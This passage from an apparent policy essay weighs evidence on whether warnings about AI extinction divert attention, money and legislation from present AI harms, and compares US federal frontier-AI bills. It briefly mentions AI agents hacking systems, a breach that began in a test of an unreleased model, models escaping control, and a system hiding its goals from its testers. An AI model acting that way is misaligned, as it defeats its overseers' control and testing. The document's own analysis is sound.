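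|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines did nothing. They adjusted the values upwards to account for this. The only clear effect on immediate harms after the adjustment is the rise in Study 1, and distraction would have caused a fall.

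The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3 on the five-point scale.

The result that pointed towards distraction came from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The P value for this fall rounded to zero before adjustment, but afterwards it was just above the usual limit for significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to see whether the earlier results would hold up. It was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. This time the rating rose slightly. The P value for the rise was 0.45 before adjustment, which implies that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

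A simple average of the two results is still a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiments don't rule out a very small distraction effect. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Britons may also react differently than Americans do. But in Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

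We can't infer how institutions behave from the ratings people give after reading headlines once. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with weeks of coverage, such as Americans saw in September 2026.

Polls after that coverage show no collapse in concern about everyday harms. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) surveyed 5,062 American adults between 28 September and 4 October and found that half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. The share very concerned that people who want work can't find it had risen from 44% in July to 48%, though AI is only one possible reason. An AP-NORC poll from the same month found that 64% of Americans thought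 AI was developing too fast, as reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Workers had been growing more anxious for some time. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year.

People answer very differently when nobody mentions AI first. Gallup's regular *Most Important Problem* poll asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, and allows more than one answer. In September 2026, 1% named computers or technology. In the preceding months the figure was either 1% or too small to round up to 1%, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of about half a per cent. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living.

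Gallup's September poll began a week before Jacob Coxon's thread, so it can't show how people reacted to the thread. But AI was still far from the top of voters' concerns in November. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on another AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

Half the public is very concerned about AI in the economy when a pollster asks, but only about one person in a hundred brings up technology unprompted. There is therefore little spontaneous public concern about AI's present harms that attention to extinction could take away. The price of food draws much more attention from both subjects than either draws from the other.

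Extinction also seems less effective than present harms at getting people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of how willing each harm made people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. On this evidence, talk of extinction probably does not make the public care less about present harms.

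### News coverage

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with press critics that coverage favours extinction over better-grounded dangers. They wrote in October 2026 that the summer's hacks by swarms of AI agents had produced a "smattering of headlines" and received orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation later did.

News organisations covered the hacks. DW, the German broadcaster, reported the one at Hugging Face in July. But Narayanan and Kapoor find it easy to see why most people didn't notice. Hacks are in the news every day, and the Hugging Face breach did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone can picture their own death.

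This explanation doesn't support the distraction argument, because the Hugging Face hack received little notice in July, before Coxon had said anything. His warning may even have drawn more attention to the hack, since he cited it in interviews. The hack also isn't a typical present harm. Many people who fear loss of control regard it as evidence for their own side, so front-page coverage of it would have done little to help victims of biased hiring software.

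The available counts compare one warning with another rather than with the hacks. Lichtenberg lists three resignations by safety-minded researchers whose posts on X made similar complaints:

| Researcher and company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

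Coxon's count later passed 150 million, roughly 150 times Sharma's. Sharma had warned only seven months earlier that "the world is in peril", so a frightening message doesn't guarantee attention. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres partly explains the difference. Polls in February and March 2026 found that a majority of Americans had turned against data centres. By September, more than 70% opposed having one nearby, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates.

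If Lichtenberg is right, anger over a present harm helped the extinction warning spread. Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it to others. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. A cascade could explain why coverage of extinction grew so quickly, but not what that coverage replaced.

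The months before September offer a rough comparison. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed in March that people had moved on from the subject and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. During that lull, in the first quarter of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion. Opposition didn't fade when extinction returned to the headlines. EconoTimes cites a poll from just before the November elections in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

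For a few weeks, extinction probably displaced other stories about AI. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of repeating "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" that the industry had fed it. He added that the hurried adoption of half-finished AI could kill people in many ways, but the news wasn't about those. Reporters who spend a week on Coxon have that much less time to cover hospital software. But *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) noted that the thread reached legislators who had largely avoided regulating AI, and some of them may go on to ask about other harms.

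To find out which effect was larger, someone would have to count stories about topics such as deepfakes and automated hiring before and after 8 September, and compare the change with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. The closest thing to such a count is from 2023, when Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction after that spring's open letters. Grunewald works on AI governance and leans towards the side that worries about catastrophe.

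Grunewald used Google searches to measure interest. After extinction became a popular subject, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose, and searches for autonomous weapons fell. Interest in AI as a whole was growing too, so Grunewald tried to separate its effects statistically from those of interest in existential risk. Most of the estimated effects of interest in existential risk were too small to distinguish from zero, but it seemed to reduce searches about copyright a little and to increase searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Several prominent critics of the extinction story also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

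Grunewald called this weak evidence, because other causes could have affected several kinds of search at once. People who looked up Bender might also have been interested in the quarrel rather than in the people AI harms. Still, the data on searches and followers don't suggest that the 2023 warnings reduced critics' audience. A temporary loss of news coverage in September 2026 is likely, but there is no proof of a lasting one.

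### Money

Donating to research on loss of control takes money from an audit of hiring software only if the donor would otherwise have paid for the audit.

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes two communities with different histories. One, usually called AI ethics, grew out of engineering ethics, law and the social sciences, and focuses on issues such as bias, transparency and inequality. The other grew out of transhumanism, internet forums about rationality, and effective altruism, and began with a small group of private donors. If donors in this second community gave up on AI, they would probably turn to pandemics, malaria or animal welfare, which effective altruists already fund. If so, their spending on AI safety takes much more money from causes like malaria bednets than from work on present harms, such as auditing AI systems.

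The early grant records fit this. Grunewald collected grants to organisations that work on present harms, from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Dividing each grant by its length gives a rough yearly amount:

| Recipient and donor | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League (Ford) | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute (Ford) | $333,000 | $550,000 |
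| AI for the People (MacArthur) | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Both 2023 Ford grants date from August, about three months after the extinction statement. Foundations often take longer than that to change direction, so these grants show only that funding did not fall immediately. But funding continued to grow. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations led in part by MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years.

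The largest donor to work on catastrophic risk from AI has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gave roughly $50 million a year around 2023. Humanity AI's annual budget is about twice that, but it also covers work on education and the arts. Other donors support each side, and the biggest AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Nobody seems to keep a reliable total for either kind of work in 2026.

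Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market listing in November made that wealth far easier to spend. If most of it goes to preventing catastrophe, that work could soon have much more money than work on present harms. The older organisations working on present harms wouldn't necessarily lose grants, but they might lose staff to better-paid jobs.

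Critics have a better example in public spending. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into the team that became its AI Safety Institute. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus dropped bias, an important present harm, while concentrating on severe dangers. But fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too, and by then the government was talking about security and economic growth rather than extinction.

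There is therefore no good evidence that private donors have moved money from work on present harms to preventing extinction, and some evidence that spending on both has grown. The British case shows that a government can narrow its spending and leave out discrimination, but fear of extinction doesn't seem to be the reason.

### Law

Concern about extinction has changed what politicians talk about. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that until recently, when policymakers discussed the risks of AI, they meant proven dangers. It cites American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 that don't list the collapse of society among those risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a major speech.

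The White House's main report on AI in 2016 already mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might drive humans extinct, but it advised that this should have little influence on current policy. In 2023, leaders began to treat the fear as a reason to act. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of distraction, though an international meeting might reasonably focus on dangers that no country can handle alone.

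What governments enacted is a better test than what they discussed. The table lists some of the most important measures from 2023 to 2026:

| Place | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024): bans on some uses and duties for AI in hiring, lending and policing | AI Act (2024): duties for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| United States, federal | Take It Down Act (2025) on sexual deepfakes | No general law on frontier models |
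| California | Laws on deepfakes (2024) and companion chatbots (2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024), SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
| New York | Law on companion chatbots (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
| Colorado | Law against discrimination by AI (2024) | None |

Present harms have received more attention from policymakers than extinction has, at least by volume. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 AI-related laws that American states had passed by 2023 and 131 by 2024, hardly any of which concerned catastrophe. Campos and Schiff write that, for such a new technology, AI ethics has had "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI commonly devote large sections to it.

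President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the first wave of extinction warnings, covered both kinds of danger. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts "resources and legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order, including both sets of provisions, on his first day in office in January 2025.

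California's record fits the distraction argument least. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on AI, including several on deepfakes, but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He said that the bill might burden the state's companies and that it ignored smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, so his concern about other dangers helped to defeat it.

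A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so it covers events far smaller than extinction. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Work on catastrophic risk evidently did not keep the legislature from also addressing a present harm.

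Newsom also vetoed SB 7 that October. It would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire workers, and he complained that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. Colorado legislators postponed the state's law against discrimination by AI after businesses objected. Both were defeats for people who put present harms first, but the opposition came from employers and technology companies worried about costs.

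Events in Europe seem at first to favour the critics more. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control but also discrimination. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The rules for hiring, lending and other sensitive uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027, and lawmakers have since delayed them.

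Europe now has duties meant partly to prevent catastrophe, while its protections for job applicants have been delayed. An AlgorithmWatch supporter could fairly say that this is the wrong order. But the Commission gave other reasons for the delay, mainly that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed simpler rules. *Nature*'s editors had welcomed the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act in June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement. Lawmakers could evidently advance protections against present harms while extinction was getting heavy news coverage.

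Legislators might still have passed more laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The distraction argument is plausible for speeches and summits but poorly supported for statutes. The clearest evidence for it would be a legislature dropping a bill on hiring or deepfakes to make time for one on extinction, and neither California's veto of SB 7 nor the delays in Colorado and Europe are examples of that.

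## Where the two agendas need the same measures and where they conflict

Legislators can pass separate laws on the two kinds of danger, as California's did, but a single measure that addressed both would save effort. Some researchers argue that the choice between present harms and existential risk is partly a false one, because enough ordinary harm could lead to catastrophe.

### How ordinary harms could add up

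In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe caused by advanced AI, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic upheaval. These harms wear down society's ability to recover until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. None of them requires superintelligence.

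A chain of this kind might run as follows:

1. Fake news reports and fake eyewitnesses become so common that people stop believing real ones.
2. Hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on AI from two or three companies, and ministers hesitate to regulate firms they can't do without.
3. Offices that have handed their work to software lose the staff who could do it by hand. Losing candidates dismiss the evidence of their defeat as fabricated, and fewer people accept the winners' authority.
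4. Someone releases an engineered virus. Many people ignore the health warnings, the weakened agencies can't trace infections, and rival governments blame each other and go to war.

There is some evidence that trust matters. In 2022, researchers writing in *The Lancet* compared Covid-19 infections in 177 countries. They estimated that if people everywhere had trusted one another as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, provided the link between trust and infections was causal.

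The harms in such a chain could raise the risk of permanent collapse by making recovery from shocks less likely, even if shocks don't become more frequent. Suppose that five severe shocks occur in a century and that a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from each. The chance of a permanent collapse is then 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. If weaker institutions raised the chance per shock to 2%, the total would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

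Nobody has measured how much AI changes that chance of recovery. The last step is the hardest to defend, because societies have recovered from terrible losses, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people.

The argument also supports some present-harms causes much more than others. It applies well to disinformation and concentrated power, but a faulty hiring program can ruin an applicant's prospects without making anyone less able to survive a pandemic. People who oppose discrimination because it is unjust shouldn't have to show that it could also contribute to extinction.

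Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, consider how today's AI might contribute to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. They use Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being an existential catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it may push governments to develop or use worse weapons.

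AI shifts power among governments, companies and citizens. Two governments that each fear the other's AI may skip safety precautions, build autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. Large companies can also put pressure on governments. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government under such pressure may struggle to impose safety rules. AI surveillance gives states more power over their citizens, which could help a tyranny last.

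Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe these routes as plausible but don't estimate how likely they are. They deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce other risks, such as helping to detect a new disease, so we can't conclude from their work whether AI makes such catastrophes more or less likely overall.

The two agendas also overlap in safety research. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of safety work on problems in current systems. Some of it aims to keep systems working when someone feeds them inputs designed to fool them (robustness), and some studies what happens inside a model (interpretability). A hospital that uses AI needs both, whether or not anyone fears extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that if people equate AI safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt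 the extinction risk will stay out of the field or resist useful safety measures.

Their sample probably understates how much research extinction risk motivates, since much of that research appears in company reports and on blogs rather than in journals. It also doesn't follow that ordinary safety research is enough, because a method that explains a hospital model's mistakes may fail on a system that is hiding its goals from its testers.

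### Whether there are really two camps

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have much in common, but in 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other". He had once thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were two names for much the same thing.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) uses "AI safety" to mean only work focused on existential risk. He found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected to describe two sides accusing each other of stealing attention. Meredith Whittaker, for example, dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". The nearest equivalents he found on the safety side were an occasional snide remark and Geoffrey Hinton's view that superintelligence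 is a graver threat than discrimination, though Hinton added that people must urgently confront discrimination as well.

Häggström based this finding on his own reading, not a count, and he says he mostly sympathizes with the safety side. The finding also covers only one kind of hostility, telling the other side to be quiet. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects complaints from ethics researchers that people in AI safety called their concerns "pet issues" or a fight over status. Some lost their careers for raising those concerns. A group that feels ignored has more reason to tell the other to be quiet than a group that already has the attention of governments, so the imbalance in such calls doesn't show which side has treated the other worse.

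Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes, though they do find real differences. People in AI safety tend to think that someone will eventually build systems nobody can control, and to care about the greatest number of people, including future generations. People in AI ethics tend to consider uncontrollable AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and to give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both groups blame competition between companies and a lack of accountability, and they support many of the same policies.

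Many other disagreements, such as whether a few companies have too much power, don't split people by agenda. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may want models open to everyone so that no company can monopolise them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over, yet support research on its catastrophic risks.

The groups can work together, as they did in a letter to the US Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They called the risks from advanced AI "plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws. The consumer groups gave up more than the others to agree. Safeguards for children who use chatbots appear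 only near the end of the letter, among measures that also "deserve Congress's attention".

### Three proposals before Congress

Congress hasn't yet passed a law on *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three serious proposals before it in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how strict they are:

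| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| Main condition on developers | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards |
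| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Nearly everything in the table concerns catastrophe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised, shows how narrow such a law can be. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That much training would take nine or ten months on 10,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that AI companies bought in 2023. A risk counted as catastrophic only if one incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The incident also had to involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or escaping control.

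Few present harms fit that definition. The hospital software that Ziad Obermeyer's team studied needed a tiny fraction of the computing power it requires. Sexual deepfakes don't count as deaths or property damage, even if a chatbot produces millions of them. If a chatbot drove 100 users to suicide in separate conversations, the company could argue that these were 100 incidents, each too small for the law to cover.

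The SAFE AI Act has the provision most useful to people AI already harms. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement that the damage be catastrophic. A small business could presumably sue if an AI agent broke into its accounts. But when a biased hiring program rejects an applicant, it is often doing what its buyer uses it for, so the applicant would probably still have to rely on discrimination law.

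State laws therefore matter more to the present-harms side than most of the federal proposals. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a much larger draft that would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) names two California laws it would have affected, one that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and another on watermarks for AI content. State rules on how people use AI would have survived, as would general civil rights and privacy laws.

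That draft would have traded some state protections against ordinary harms for federal rules on catastrophe. Groups focused on AI safety rejected it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called it a "generational mistake" because states needed freedom to address emerging harms. Trahan now proposes to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

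Lawmakers have mostly put present harms in other bills. Sen. Adam Schiff has a separate one with a Republican senator to protect children from chatbots, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). The workforce and education parts of the June draft also became separate bills. Rep. Pramila Jayapal would keep the subjects together. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which AI companies would need a public charter, a union representative on the board and federal approval for high-risk systems. With separate bills, one can pass when the other fails, but Congress may pass the one on catastrophe and never return to the rest.

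### Measures that could serve both

**Incident reporting** helps both agendas if legislators define an incident broadly. Nobody keeps a good count of the harm chatbots do, and outsiders learn of most accidents at AI labs only when a company chooses to reveal them. The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

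A narrow definition of reportable incidents can leave out even those that concern people who fear catastrophe. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems companies offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

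**Outside audits** have unusually wide support. Rep. Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both favour them. The September accord between President Trump and the heads of several AI companies also includes outside auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. The trade group NetChoice objects to compulsory audits because they might expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

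Auditors who test whether a model will help design a virus won't find out whether it ranks job applicants by race. A law could require both tests at little extra expense, since the auditors would already have access to the model, but the audit requirement in the July FRONTIER Act covered only catastrophic risk.

**Liability** works better for present harms than for extinction. Adam Raine's parents and the applicants suing Workday are already using the courts, though technology companies have fought stricter liability, as they did when California debated SB 1047. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and liability weakens well before that point. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, which gives it only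 a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Liability can still make developers more careful about small accidents that might lead to large ones.

**Whistleblower protection** may be the easiest measure to share. The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported any breach of federal law in the "development, deployment, or operation" of AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have protected an engineer who reported a hiring program that broke civil rights law, or a company that hid a break-in it was obliged to disclose. But the clause covered only illegal conduct, and no federal law forbids racing to build superintelligence, so it would have done little for an employee who said what Jacob Coxon said. Companies worry that protected employees will reveal secrets.

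**Limits on military use** would protect people whom armies are killing now and keep weapons away from a system that might escape control. The main objectors are governments that fear their rivals won't accept the same limits. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among those opposed. The July FRONTIER Act excluded lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A rule that a person must approve each target may achieve little. The officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham said the Israeli military followed such a rule in Gaza but spent only about 20 seconds on each name.

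### Where the conflict is real

Compute thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations, spare small companies from rules meant for a few very large ones. They also exclude most of the software that now decides who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The two agendas need not conflict if other laws cover these smaller systems, but they do when the threshold law replaces those laws or when a regulator has too few staff to enforce both. The threshold matters even when a single law addresses both kinds of harm. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would test for serious damage to civil liberties and competition as well as loss of control, but only in models above 10^26 operations.

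The threshold may eventually fail the other side too, because a dangerous model could fall below it as developers learn to train models more efficiently. According to the summary of the July FRONTIER Act, the regulator can raise the threshold, but the summary does not mention lowering it.

A pause in development would mainly serve people who fear extinction. Workers might gain time to adjust, but a pause would not restrict the models that employers and armies already use. It could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors, which would concentrate power further.

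Even people who fear extinction disagree about a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. But Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act falls between these positions. Its regulator could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September, could veto any of these proposals.

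The sharpest conflict concerns *open models*, which anyone can download and run. A government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards. People who fear engineered viruses or runaway agents therefore have strong reasons to want the most capable models kept closed.

Closed models, however, leave researchers dependent on the companies they are investigating. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan didn't need permission to test how language models rank résumés, because they chose models they could download. Small firms and poorer countries also use open models to avoid relying on a few American suppliers. Bristow and colleagues list the danger of open models among the disagreements that don't follow the split between the two camps, and people focused on present harms do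 disagree about it. Open image generators let abusers make sexual deepfakes on their own computers, where no company can refuse the request.

Accumulative risk makes the choice harder. Restricting open models makes some decisive catastrophes less likely, but it also concentrates power in the few companies that remain, which is one of the harms in the accumulative chain. Giving approved researchers access to closed models is a partial solution, because they could look for bias without dangerous models being released. But this would help academics much more than it would help a small firm in Nairobi that wants to run its own system. How much openness to give up therefore depends on how dangerous a particular model is, and a regulator would have to test the model before release, because an open release can't be reversed.
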